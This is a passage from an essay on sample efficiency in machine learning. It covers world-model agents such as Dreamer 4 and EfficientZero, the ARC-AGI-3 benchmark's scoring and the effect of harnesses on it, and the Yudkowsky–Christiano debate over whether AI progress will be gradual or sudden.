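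Dreamer 4 also outperformed VPT while using 100 times less data. VPT is an earlier OpenAI agent that learned from about 270,000 hours of online video. Some of Dreamer 4's advantage comes from better information. It had recordings of players' actions and a list of intermediate tasks leading to diamonds, while VPT learned from a program's guesses about players' actions and had no instructions about which task to do next. A simple imitation agent that used the recorded actions without task instructions also beat VPT.

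Dreamer 4's model also learned from video that had no record of the player's actions. When only 100 of the 2,541 hours included actions, it achieved 85% of the gain of a model given actions for every hour on one measure of image accuracy, and 100% on another. A system might therefore learn most of what it needs to know about how a world behaves from video alone, and learn the effects of its own actions from much less data. The evidence so far comes from one game and some early tests on robot video.

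### The era of experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, expect experience to replace human data as the main source of progress. Their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* argues that useful human data are running out and that imitation cannot lead to discoveries people have not made. They want agents that learn over long periods from the effects of their own actions, with rewards from the world, such as exam results or health measurements. One of their examples is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated another 100 million by working with a proof checker.

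The example supports their forecast for mathematics, but most other work has no equivalent of the proof checker. In education, exam results can serve as a reward, though they arrive slowly and miss much of what a good school does. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, has replied to Sutton that animals don't learn from nothing, because evolution prepares them. He regards training on human text as a crude substitute for that preparation. The self-play results with language models fit his view well, since the gains depended heavily on the starting model.

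In his reply to Silver and Sutton, Byrnes accepts that agents that learn from experience could become very capable, but argues that the two have no adequate plan for choosing rewards that would keep such agents from harming people. A measurable reward is useful for training only as long as getting more of it remains what people want.

### Three readings of the gap

Some of the difference in sample efficiency between people and machines probably remains after allowing for unequal starting points, and writers draw different conclusions from it. Byrnes thinks the brain uses a much better learning algorithm that nobody has yet found. He guesses that a human-level system could run, and even train from scratch, on something like a single consumer graphics card. He bases this guess mainly on his estimate of how much computation the brain does, and less on sample efficiency, so showing that some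 data comparisons are unfair weakens his position less than it might seem to.

Yarrow Bouchard, a writer sceptical of short AI timelines, also thinks something fundamental is missing, but concludes that general intelligence is far off. Bouchard lists six unsolved research problems: data efficiency, planning at several levels of detail, continual learning, learning from video, generalization and reliability. Bouchard thinks that scaling up existing models would solve none of these problems, and that nobody can predict when basic research will solve them.

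In-context learning and Dreamer 4 are evidence against Bouchard's strongest claims, that language models have made no progress on these problems and that learning from video lacks a workable method. The timeline also doesn't follow from the gap in sample efficiency alone, because if one missing algorithm explains the gap, somebody could find that algorithm next year. A machine also doesn't have to learn as efficiently as a person to do the same work, since developers can copy it once it is trained. A lasting gap would matter most for work that changes faster than developers can retrain the system.

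The June 2026 essay rejects the premise that Byrnes and Bouchard share. It attributes most of the gap to unequal comparisons, such as comparing adults with randomly initialized networks, a problem that Dubey and colleagues' experiments help to show. It predicts that known methods will close most of the rest but require more computation. In games, these methods include planning in learned models and practising on imagined experience. For text, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write new documents related to those it already had. With the extra documents, a language model gained up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times more original text would have brought.

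Brain size is another part of the essay's explanation. The brain has around 150 trillion synapses, about 15 times the rumoured number of weights in one of the largest models, and larger networks usually need less data. But the scaling law to which the essay appeals gives size only a limited role:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here L is the loss, N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A, B, α and β are fitted constants. If the size and data terms start out equal, making the network infinitely large removes only the size term, so the data term can at most double before the loss exceeds its original value. The training data can therefore shrink by a factor of at most 2^(1/β), which is roughly 7 to 12 for published estimates of β between about 0.28 and 0.37. This is far less than the factor of 100,000 or more in the word comparison. The brain may follow a different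 law, but under this one, size can't explain most of the gap.

Byrnes thinks that if an existing general algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours after a childhood's worth of other experience, companies would have used it, because it would have been much easier than the methods they used. The essay answers that such a system might not fit in a car. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at 4 bits each, nearly 5,000 times fewer than the brain's synapses. This memory limit may explain why companies don't sell such a system, but a demonstration could use a data centre and a simulator. The essay gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Nobody has tried it, and two years of driving is still several hundred times as much as 30 hours.

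Byrnes also accepts that "the brain is like an enormous language model" is a coherent explanation, but he thinks it is false because people keep learning throughout life, plan with a model of the world, and have brain circuits that look nothing like a language model's layers. He agrees with the essay that planning with learned models is largely missing from today's text-trained systems, but disagrees about how much compute adding it would take. EfficientZero made up for limited gameplay with heavy replay and search, which supports the essay's claim about known methods but doesn't rule out an undiscovered method that needs less compute.

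## Tests on games that neither people nor machines have seen before

Language models are trained on text that includes a great deal about chess and Atari games, so a good score in these games may come from memory. The ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-3 to test how quickly a system learns games that its training text could not have covered. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. In September another model scored 99.9% in one of two official setups and 62.7% in the other.

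### Games without instructions

*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the public games, LS20. The player carries a symbol around a grid and has to make it match a target. Touching certain markers rotates the symbol or changes its colour. The player has limited energy, and each refuelling station works only once. The player gets no instructions about the rules or the goal.

According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), every game uses a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours and offers at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo button and selecting a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

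The designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". They assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, for example that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. Dubey and colleagues' experiments suggest that this knowledge still helps people a lot, since their players could finish a game made of plain blocks, though more slowly.

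Players use actions both to explore and to carry out a plan. If the shortest solution to a level takes 12 actions and a player uses 8 more to learn what the keys do, the total is 20. The score depends on this total, which excludes anything the system does internally between actions, such as reasoning or running code.

There are 135 games in three sets:

- 25 public games, which show people what the test is like.
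- 55 semi-private games, which the foundation uses to test commercial models over the internet, with a small risk that the games leak.
- 55 fully private games, for its prize competition.

The hidden games are harder than the public ones and are designed to work differently. The foundation keeps public-set scores off its official leaderboard because developers can study those games in advance. To demonstrate the problem, it released a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves.

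### Who sets the human standard

Ten members of the public tried each game once. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by how many actions they took. The baseline is the middle player's count, or the higher of the middle two if an even number finished.

That standard is higher than an average person's performance. It excludes people who never completed the level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten players finished each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

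The testing conditions may also have led people to use more actions. Participants had 90 minutes, received $5 for each game they solved and got nothing extra for solving it in few actions. A person in a hurry may press a key to see what happens, while a model doesn't face the same time pressure and can reason at length before each move. OpenAI notes that models are not told how they will be scored either.

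The choice of games, however, favoured people. The foundation tested 414 candidate games and kept only those that people had managed to solve. The selection of games in Atari 100k favours machines.

### The scoring formula

The score is called *relative human action efficiency*, or RHAE. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the system takes a, then

level score = (h/a)².

The ratio h/a is the system's sample efficiency divided by the human's, with each action counting as one sample. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A system gets 0 for any level it doesn't complete.

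Later levels count for more. With level numbers as weights,

game score = Σ (level number × level score) / Σ (level numbers).

Suppose a game has three levels with a baseline of 10 actions each. An agent completes the first in 10 actions and the second in 20, then fails the third. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0, so its game score is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0) / (1 + 2 + 3) = (1 + 0.5) / 6 = 25%.

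Completing the third level in 10 actions would have raised this to 75%. The final RHAE is the average over all games.

Two limits prevent an unusually fast level from distorting the result. The formula caps h/a at 1.15, and a game score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 3/6 in the example. In the original March scoring, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports, being faster than the baseline earned nothing. Under the April revision, a fast level can make up for a slow one in the same game. (The formula squares the capped ratio, which allows up to 132% for a level, but the text of the foundation's paper gives the maximum as 115%.)

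To save money, the foundation stops a system that uses five times the human number of actions on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, because a level completed at that pace would earn only 4%. But stopping also prevents the system from reaching later levels. In a game with five levels, a system that needed six times the human number of actions on the first level and matched it on the other four would score about 94% without the rule and 0% with it. The rule penalizes any system that explores heavily at first and then plays well, though there may be few of them.

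### Scores from March to November 2026

These are official scores on the semi-private games:

| Date | Model | Setup | RHAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

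The March figure uses the April scoring. At that time Google's best model scored 0.40%, OpenAI's 0.20% and xAI's 0.10%.

OpenAI released a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that it was the first model to reach 100%. That would be 0.1 points above the earlier Astra's score with the Provider Adapter, but 37 points above its score with the standard setup.

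A system could score 62.7% by completing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or by playing perfectly in a little over 34 of the 55 games and failing completely in the rest. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* suggests that the second is closer to the truth. ARC Prize's researchers found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. They had expected models to solve games but waste many more actions than people.

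With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Because of the caps in RHAE, that margin adds little to Astra's score, and a future system that needed half as many actions as Astra could hardly score higher.

RHAE also does not measure computation. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra learns these games more efficiently than people by the count that Gwern defended, which includes only real interactions. The results do not show whether it gets more out of each interaction or does far more computation on it.

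### What each harness measures

The two setups differ in their *harness*, the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and turns. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface. The model sees the game and can write notes for later turns, but the harness discards its private reasoning after each action. The Provider Adapter uses features built by the model's developer to keep that reasoning and to summarize the conversation when it grows too long.

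OpenAI had pointed out the difference in July. It found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves from its record. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and added summaries, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

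ARC Prize then tested Astra in both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the bottom row, reasoning is switched off, so the adapter should have little private reasoning to preserve, yet the score is still 61 points higher. Most of the benefit may therefore come from keeping a better record of the game so far. Oddly, Astra also did worse in the Standard harness with low effort than with none, so the figures in that column don't simply measure how well it reasons.

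ARC Prize uses the harnesses for different purposes. The Standard harness compares models under identical conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to pass with it. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer intended. A comparison between models must therefore use the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Astra scored 62.7% on the harness used for Sol.

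The adapter seems fairer for comparing AI with people. People remember their earlier thoughts without writing them down, and a test that erases an AI's earlier thoughts measures note-taking as well as learning.

The foundation had a good reason to distrust harnesses, though. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The designers had evidently built in strategies that suited some games, so the score partly measured the designers' intelligence. The Provider Adapter contains no advice about games, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

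The objection does apply to many near-perfect scores that companies announce. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Claude Opus 5 in the company's own harness. The official score is 30.16%. ARC Prize lists custom harnesses on a separate leaderboard. Developers report their own ARC-AGI-3 scores there, on public games, and ARC Prize generally does not verify them.

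### Why ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI

ARC Prize's definition of AGI requires a system to match people's learning efficiency in any skill, and Astra has matched it only in one family of small games. ARC Prize says these games have fixed rules, definite goals and no randomness, and lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. It considers Astra meaningful progress toward generalization. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, calling the model a "meaningful step change", partly because of how efficiently it learns new environments.

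The foundation can consistently treat low scores as a measure of the distance to AGI without treating a high score as proof of AGI, if passing the test is necessary for AGI but not sufficient. It says it made clear at launch that a perfect score would not be proof. The harness results, however, are a problem for its position. If a change in memory settings can nearly triple a score, the earlier low scores were weaker evidence of a missing ability than they appeared.

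### Simple strategies in the public games

Liew, an independent researcher, doubts that the public games test exploration at all. Liew (2026), in *Explore Before You Solve*, reports that simple strategies work in all 25:

- A single blind action is enough in 10 games.
- One test action followed by another works in 5.
- Repeating the same action works in 9, sometimes up to 200 times.
- Trying a variety of actions works in 1.

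Taken literally, this would mean that one key press can finish a game with six or more levels. That is hard to believe, because the foundation let random agents play for a million steps to check that they could not beat any level after the first. The successes probably include runs that only completed the first level or triggered a software fault. Liew found one such fault, in which selecting a cell without giving its coordinates bypasses 18 of the games. In the game that Liew's agent solved most reliably, the software logged an error just before registering the win, and 200 random actions did not solve that game.

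Liew's scores are not comparable with official ones either. The paper's formula omits the level weights and the cap on each game. Liew reports 0.5290 for an agent that solved two of five games, which is exactly the average if each solved game scores 1.15², or 132%, and the others score zero.

The paper is therefore weak evidence that the games are trivial, but it supports the foundation's warning against using public scores. It also describes a competition program that scored 30% by searching through action sequences in advance and then playing the ones that worked. If the search ran in copies of the games, those trials were samples in the usual sense, and the score is weak evidence that the program can learn from few samples.

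### The same kind of game in text

In *DiG-bench* (2026), Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues suspected that much of the difficulty of ARC-AGI-3 lies in seeing and reasoning about a grid, so they rewrote five of its public games as text, with the whole state in a short string. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the semi-private games in March, completed every level of all five. It took 29 steps per level on average, compared with 47 for people. The medians were 24 for Gemini and 23 for people, so a few slow levels account for most of the difference in the averages.

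On these versions, people had no advantage in the number of steps they took. The foundation had argued that poor perception was not holding models back, because Opus 4.6 could score 97.1% on a game through the same interface with the Duke harness. But that harness let the model write code to analyse the grids, which could have compensated for poor perception.

The comparison covers only five public games, and Battleday and colleagues could not reproduce the spatial parts of the puzzles exactly. They also used only the best human play and the best Gemini run for each game. The results show that Gemini could discover rules of roughly this complexity, but they do not show how much of its failure on the original games came from the grid and how much from the official harness.

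DiG-bench contains 70 new text games that are meant to be hard to figure out. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Many games include a sandbox where players can experiment, and extra steps do not lower the score. For each game, at least one person won on a first attempt, sometimes after more than an hour. Claude Opus 5, the best of the models tested on the full set, won 50 games, and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18.

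When Battleday and colleagues gave Gemini a short description of each game's rules, it won 69. This is strong evidence that Gemini struggled mainly to discover the rules, since it could nearly always use them once told. Gemini and people took similar numbers of steps (46 and 49) on levels that both completed, but this comparison excludes every level Gemini failed.

Opus 5 had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with a harness called Prime Agent, but on the two hardest tiers of DiG-bench it did no better with the harness than without it.

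### Writing down the rules as a program

Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, makes a model state its theory of a game precisely. The model works through a loop:

1. It writes a program that predicts the next screen from the current one and an action.
2. The harness runs the program on everything that has happened so far and reports any wrong predictions.
3. The model searches inside the corrected program for a sequence of actions that wins the level or tests an uncertain rule.
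4. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as the game departs from the prediction.

Tsividis and colleagues' EMPA planned in a similar way, but its rules were written in a language its programmers supplied. Schema uses a text-trained model to generate suitable rules, which lets it handle a wider range of games.

On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, Schema raised Claude Fable 5's score from 58.7% in an ordinary coding harness to 99.2%. With Schema, the model won all 25 games and used 57% as many actions as the human baseline. Zeng and colleagues then removed parts of Schema one at a time and tested it with a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, on the ten games with the longest human baselines. The full system scored 72.9%. The score fell to 58.8% when the model described the rules in prose instead of code, to 62.3% without the check against past play, to 59.2% without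 the planning tools, and to 52.4% without the check after each action.

The game LS20 helps explain the last result. Without that check, the agent assumed that it could refuel at the same station twice, and it kept following its plan for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, until it ran out of energy. Each part of the harness helps, but the model still scored over 50% when any one part was removed, so the harness accounts for only part of the score.

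Schema also did well on the 21 public DiG-bench games. GPT-6 Astra at medium effort won 19 games with Schema and 11 with a basic harness. At maximum effort, it won all 21 with Schema and 19 with the basic harness. Schema's gains therefore carried over to a second kind of game, unlike Prime Agent's, though all these results come from public sets.

Astra does something similar without being required to. ARC Prize found that Astra kept compact notes on objects, rules and plans in its own code-like shorthand. In a harness that let it run programs, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added modules for combat and moving guards as it encountered them. Astra writes down its model of a game after a few actions and can correct a rule as soon as it sees an exception, whereas EfficientZero stores its model in network weights that it adjusts over 100,000 steps.

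### How the test differs from Atari 100k

| | Atari 100k | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Usually random weights | A model with vast prior training |
| Limit on play | 100,000 steps per game | Five times the human baseline per level |
| Feedback | Points during play | Mainly the completion of a level |
| What the score compares | Points after a fixed amount of play | Actions needed to complete each level |
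| Where learning takes place | In the network's weights | In notes and the conversation |
| Test material | The game used in training | Levels and games new to the player |

ARC-AGI-3 is closer to what Dorner recommended, because it holds the achievement fixed and counts the samples needed to reach it. But it counts only samples from the new game, not the model's original training data. Atari 100k comes much closer to counting all the data an agent learns from.

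An agent that starts from random weights would have little chance on ARC-AGI-3. If the baseline for a level is 10 actions, the test stops the agent after 50, when EfficientZero would still be acting almost at random. The closest example of such an agent won a preview competition in 2025. It trained a small network during play to predict which actions would change the screen, and scored 12.58% on three hidden games. The leading models scored far lower at the 2026 release, although the games and scoring differed. The foundation describes the agent's method as an informed search that could find a winning combination by chance.

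The rise from 0.50% to 99.9% therefore shows that large models have become much better at using prior knowledge in unfamiliar games, not that networks trained from scratch learn more from each sample. Unlike Chollet's formula, RHAE has no term for prior knowledge, though the foundation tries to make that knowledge less useful by making the games unlike existing ones.

Nobody outside the companies can easily check how unfamiliar the games are to the models. The foundation suspects that models had trained on its earlier puzzles, because Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour numbering without being told it. Battleday and colleagues speculate that developers now train models by reinforcement learning in so many environments that many short games are intermediate between ones the models have already met. If so, practice in other games may have contributed to the ARC-AGI-3 scores, and a full count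 of samples would include that practice.

### Mastering any new game in tens of hours

Julian Togelius, who studies games and AI at New York University, and his colleagues set a more demanding standard. As NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* summarizes their paper, a truly general player should learn any new game from scratch in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours. It should do so without earlier exposure to the game or massive simulation. They argue that no existing approach comes close:

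- Reinforcement learning needs too much play, and small changes to a game can defeat a trained agent.
- Planning needs a fast and accurate simulator, which most video games don't provide.
- Language models do badly in unfamiliar games unless people build game-specific software around them, and have no good way to accumulate knowledge over long periods of play.

The claim about language models no longer holds up well for small turn-based games. Astra scores 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, and needs no game-specific software for either. The claim about simulators is also weaker than it was, because Schema and Astra can build their own simulator of a simple game from a few observations. The claim about reinforcement learning needs qualifying too, since the best Atari 100k agents need far less than tens of hours for the games they master. They still fail the standard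 because it applies to any game, and they master only some.

ARC-AGI-3 cannot settle whether a model meets the full standard. People who solved its games took a median of about eight minutes, whereas a player who makes 15 decisions a second for 30 hours makes 1.6 million decisions and has to react in time as well as work out the rules. Results on longer tests are somewhat encouraging. On MazeBench, Schema with Astra kept making progress over tens of thousands of interactions and matched the median of the top 50 human players. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has finished Pokémon FireRed from screen images alone and beaten a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended.

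Pokémon FireRed is an old game that people have described in great detail, Slay the Spire 2 is a sequel, and neither depends much on fast reactions. A stricter test would use a newly released action game unlike earlier ones, give the model the same 30 hours that skilled newcomers get, and keep people from adjusting its software during the test.

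## The dispute over which advances count as significant

OpenAI and ARC Prize agree about what GPT-6 Astra scored on ARC-AGI-3, but not about how much the model matters. Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the model a "generational leap" and personally believes the company has reached AGI. ARC Prize does not call the model AGI. Researchers had a similar argument about EfficientZero in November 2021, a few days after it appeared. Several forecasts from those years also depended on how fast machines would learn games.

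### A possible counterexample to gradual progress

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who both study the risks of advanced AI, disagree about how it will arrive. Christiano expects steady progress wherever many people work on a problem, and he expects many people to work on anything worth a lot of money. He therefore expects transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape the economy, to come from a crowded field with few large jumps. Yudkowsky thinks it could come from a line of work that few people were watching.

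On 3 November Yudkowsky wrote that EfficientZero, if the reported results were true, struck him as "straight-up falsifying Paul's view as applied to modern-day AI". The jump looked large to him, and it came in planning with learned models, which he considered the work most relevant to general intelligence. DeepMind had also put substantial effort into the same approach with MuZero.

Christiano had three answers. The first was that few people had worked on the benchmark. Atari 100k was about two years old, and he doubted that MuZero's developers had tuned it for so little data. Even when MuZero was published, the record belonged to SPR, which came from a much smaller academic group.

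The second was that the new agent combined two known methods, adding SPR's prediction of later hidden states to MuZero's search. Christiano guessed that academics, if asked beforehand, would have expected a combination to need far fewer samples but more computation, and that they hadn't built one because MuZero is hard to implement. The primer *EfficientZero* likewise summarizes the agent as "MuZero plus SPR". Beth Barnes, another researcher in the conversation, found the addition so obvious that she was confused about why DeepMind hadn't already tried it. People had been discussing the idea since about 2018.

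Christiano's third answer was that predicting future frames of Atari games quickly has "tiny economic relevance", so his view implied no strong prediction about it.

These answers could look like excuses, and Christiano admitted that Yudkowsky might not trust judgments made in hindsight. But Christiano also described what would have counted against him. If DeepMind had tried hard in 2020 to learn the easier Atari games from little data and failed, he would have given a new project of similar size only a 10–20% chance of big progress.

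Yudkowsky replied that general intelligence might arrive in this way, through something few people had worked on since a prototype two years earlier. He added that if Christiano could disregard a jump on Atari because nobody made money from it, he should also disregard most of the smooth trends that seemed to support gradual progress, because those benchmarks weren't profitable either. This seems right, and it makes EfficientZero a poor test of their disagreement. Christiano answered that most things people work on a lot do improve gradually, and said he would rather make predictions in advance than argue over isolated past events.

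### How large was the jump?

Ye and colleagues claim on the front page of their paper that EfficientZero beat the previous record by 170% in mean score and 180% in median score. A score that is 180% better is 2.8 times as high, which matches the medians (116.0 / 41.5 ≈ 2.8). Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, started from this claim but first read the percentages as factors of 1.7 and 1.8, which did not seem like a huge leap to him.

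Yudkowsky considered such score ratios meaningless. He wanted to know how many more samples or how much more computation the earlier method would have needed to reach the same score. Christiano agreed that frames were the natural unit.

Nobody had run that comparison, so Gwern estimated it from a chart. On the same amount of play, MuZero had reached about 50% of the human score and EfficientZero about 190%. If an agent's score rises in proportion to its play, then

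score = k × frames, so frames needed = target score / k,

and MuZero would need 190/50, or 3.8 times, as many frames. Gwern gave this as 760,000 frames instead of 200,000. (The budget is actually 400,000 frames, which would make it 1.52 million, but the ratio is the same.)

The figures 2.8 and 3.8 differ mainly because Shah's compares EfficientZero with SPR and Gwern's compares it with the weaker MuZero. One appears to compare scores and the other samples, but these ratios are always equal if scores rise in proportion to samples. The choice of average also matters. In Ye and colleagues' table, the MuZero baseline has a mean of 56% and a median of 22.7%, so Gwern's method gives a factor of 3.4 for the mean and 5.1 for the median.

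Gwern assumed that the score grew linearly with the number of frames because the agents seemed to be in the early part of their learning curves, before progress slows. Shah had warned that Atari curves often level off. If the score grew with the square root of the number of frames instead, MuZero would need about 14 times as many frames (3.8²). If MuZero levelled off below the target, no amount of play would be enough. Christiano did not fully accept Gwern's estimate and thought the true factor was probably above four.

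MuZero's other results suggest that he was right to doubt it. The sample-efficient version had a median of 731% after 200 million frames, so it does not level off below EfficientZero's 116%. A simple curve that passes through 22.7% at 400,000 frames and 731% at 200 million has the form

score ∝ frames^0.56,

and it reaches 116% after about 7.4 million frames, nearly 20 times EfficientZero's budget. If SPR's curve had the same shape, SPR would have needed about six times the budget. This is a very rough check, because the two MuZero figures come from different sets of games and different versions of the agent. It shows how little the evidence fixes the size of the jump, which could be anywhere from about 3 to 20.

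Whether a jump of that size is surprising depends on how large earlier gains were. Christiano guessed that MuZero was twice as sample-efficient as the best method of the year before, which was perhaps four times as efficient as its predecessor. If those guesses are right, another fourfold gain would fit the pattern, but a 20-fold gain would be surprising.

He also checked individual games, treating SimPLe, then the better of MuZero and SPR, then EfficientZero as three equally spaced points in time. He counted eight games, less than a third of the total, in which EfficientZero's gain was both significant and clearly faster than the previous one. Dorner, who had measured the earlier trend, said the improvement did not look extremely off-trend, though it was a bit more than he would have expected that year.

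### Why DeepMind worked on Atari at all

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher in the conversation, raised an objection to Christiano's first answer. Ngo expected Yudkowsky to argue that DeepMind regarded both sample efficiency and progress on games like Atari as important steps toward AGI. If smooth progress comes from people working directly toward AGI, DeepMind should have been working on sample efficiency in such games.

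Christiano replied that learning Atari games in two hours was not a very interesting benchmark, even for sample efficiency, and had nothing to do with how people learn such games quickly. He thought there was about a 50% chance that DeepMind agreed. Ngo then asked why, in that case, DeepMind had put so much effort into Agent57, a 2020 program that beat the human baseline in all 57 standard Atari games, and into applying MuZero to Atari.

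Christiano answered that "Atari" covers many different problems, and that one network that learns all 57 games would interest him more than a network that learns one game extremely fast. He said Agent57 had completed an old task that people still cared about, partly because nobody could say that its developers had picked the task to suit their program. He also said Atari was a shrinking part of DeepMind's work, and he could think of only two posts about it on the company's blog in four years.

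This explains why DeepMind might have neglected the two-hour version. It doesn't show that the company thought the problem unimportant, and Shah was confident that at least some people there disagreed with Christiano. A large laboratory can overlook an easy improvement for ordinary reasons. Shah speculated, for example, that DeepMind preferred a single algorithm that also works well in board games.

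### Whether money shows where progress matters

Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's view depended on assuming that the work leading to AGI would be mainstream. Christiano agreed that something like this was essential. He said EfficientZero's field attracted less work than language modelling did in 2016 or computer vision did in 2014, and that both of those attracted less then than they did in 2021. He expected anything close to transformative AI to be far more crowded than any of these fields. He also said he would be really surprised if the EfficientZero paper turned out to be a crucial ingredient in making reinforcement learning work for robots.

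Yudkowsky objected that general intelligence may not be very profitable until there is a lot of it. He argued that an investor who wanted faster cheetahs would have copied falcons and ignored early humans, because a species needs a great deal of intelligence before it can travel faster than a cheetah runs. Investors might likewise overlook the most important line of research until very late.

Christiano thought the analogy left out the fact that engineers can use an early AI system in their own work, whereas natural selection could not use human intelligence to breed better cheetahs. He thought the interesting part of Yudkowsky's claim was that systems short of AGI would not already be useful to engineers in this way.

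Events since 2021 have mostly supported Christiano's view. The strongest results on unfamiliar games came from text-trained models, which had attracted far more work than low-data Atari agents. Learned models of the world have also become commercially useful, but through the work of large companies rather than small Atari projects. According to the June 2026 essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, Waymo trains its driving software on billions of miles inside a simulator derived from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes, and Tesla uses a model built from its cars' video. But Yudkowsky's claim was about the last step to general intelligence, so these examples can't refute it if that step is still to come.

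### Six tests applied to three results

People in these debates use at least six tests of whether an advance is significant, often without saying which. The table applies them to EfficientZero, AlphaZero and Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3.

| Test | EfficientZero (2021) | AlphaZero (2017) | Astra on ARC-AGI-3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples saved | Yes, compared with earlier agents | No, it played tens of millions of games | Yes, compared with people, if earlier training doesn't count |
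| Departure from trend | In some games | Unclear, since chess programs were already superhuman | A very fast rise, but on a test only six months old |
| Effort already spent | Little | Decades of work on game programs | A great deal on the models, little on this test |
| Economic value | Very little | Little directly | Little from the games, more from the model |
| Breadth | One method, a new network for each game | One method, a new network for each game | One model for every game |
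| Obstacle removed | The need for weeks of play per game, in easier games | The need for human examples | The need for instructions in small turn-based games |

AlphaZero is the clearest example of the tests conflicting. It badly fails the test of sample efficiency, but it used a general method to defeat a leading program in each of its three games, after people had spent decades writing specialized programs. Someone who looked only at samples would call it a step backward, which would be odd because it learned without any human games.

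Even the first test depends on whether simulated games count as samples, and Gwern and Byrnes disagree about that. If AlphaZero had learned the rules from 100 real games and simulated the rest of its 40 million, Gwern would count only the real games, a 400,000-fold reduction, while Byrnes would count all 40 million and find no reduction.

EfficientZero does well on sample efficiency but poorly on economic value, and commentators drew different conclusions from how little earlier work had gone into sample efficiency. Christiano thought this made the jump in performance less surprising and therefore weaker evidence for sudden progress. Yudkowsky took it as a reminder that important work can be neglected. The primer on EfficientZero treats it as a sign that reinforcement learning still had plenty of room for easy improvement, because one paper had found three useful changes, none of which required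 a big new idea.

The last test depends on what a person doubted beforehand, so two people can reasonably disagree about whether a result passes it. One commenter in a forum discussion of EfficientZero called poor sample efficiency one of the strongest arguments that deep learning would not be enough for AGI, so the result was significant to that commenter. Christiano's expectations did not rest on that argument, so he had much less reason to change his mind.

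Astra passes more of the tests than the other two, but with caveats. ARC Prize based its human baselines on about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles, so Astra's advantage is over ordinary first-time players, not experts. Axios describes the model's economic value as bringing AI agents closer to doing complex professional work on their own, but the model would have that value even if nobody had tested it on games. ARC-AGI-3 had existed for only six months, which is too short to establish a trend that Astra could have broken.

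The tests also concern two different questions, so a result can be strong evidence on one and nearly irrelevant to the other. Departure from trend and earlier effort are relevant to whether AI will advance in leaps, the subject of the 2021 argument. Breadth and removed obstacles are more relevant to how far away general intelligence is.

### The "Atari fifty" forecast

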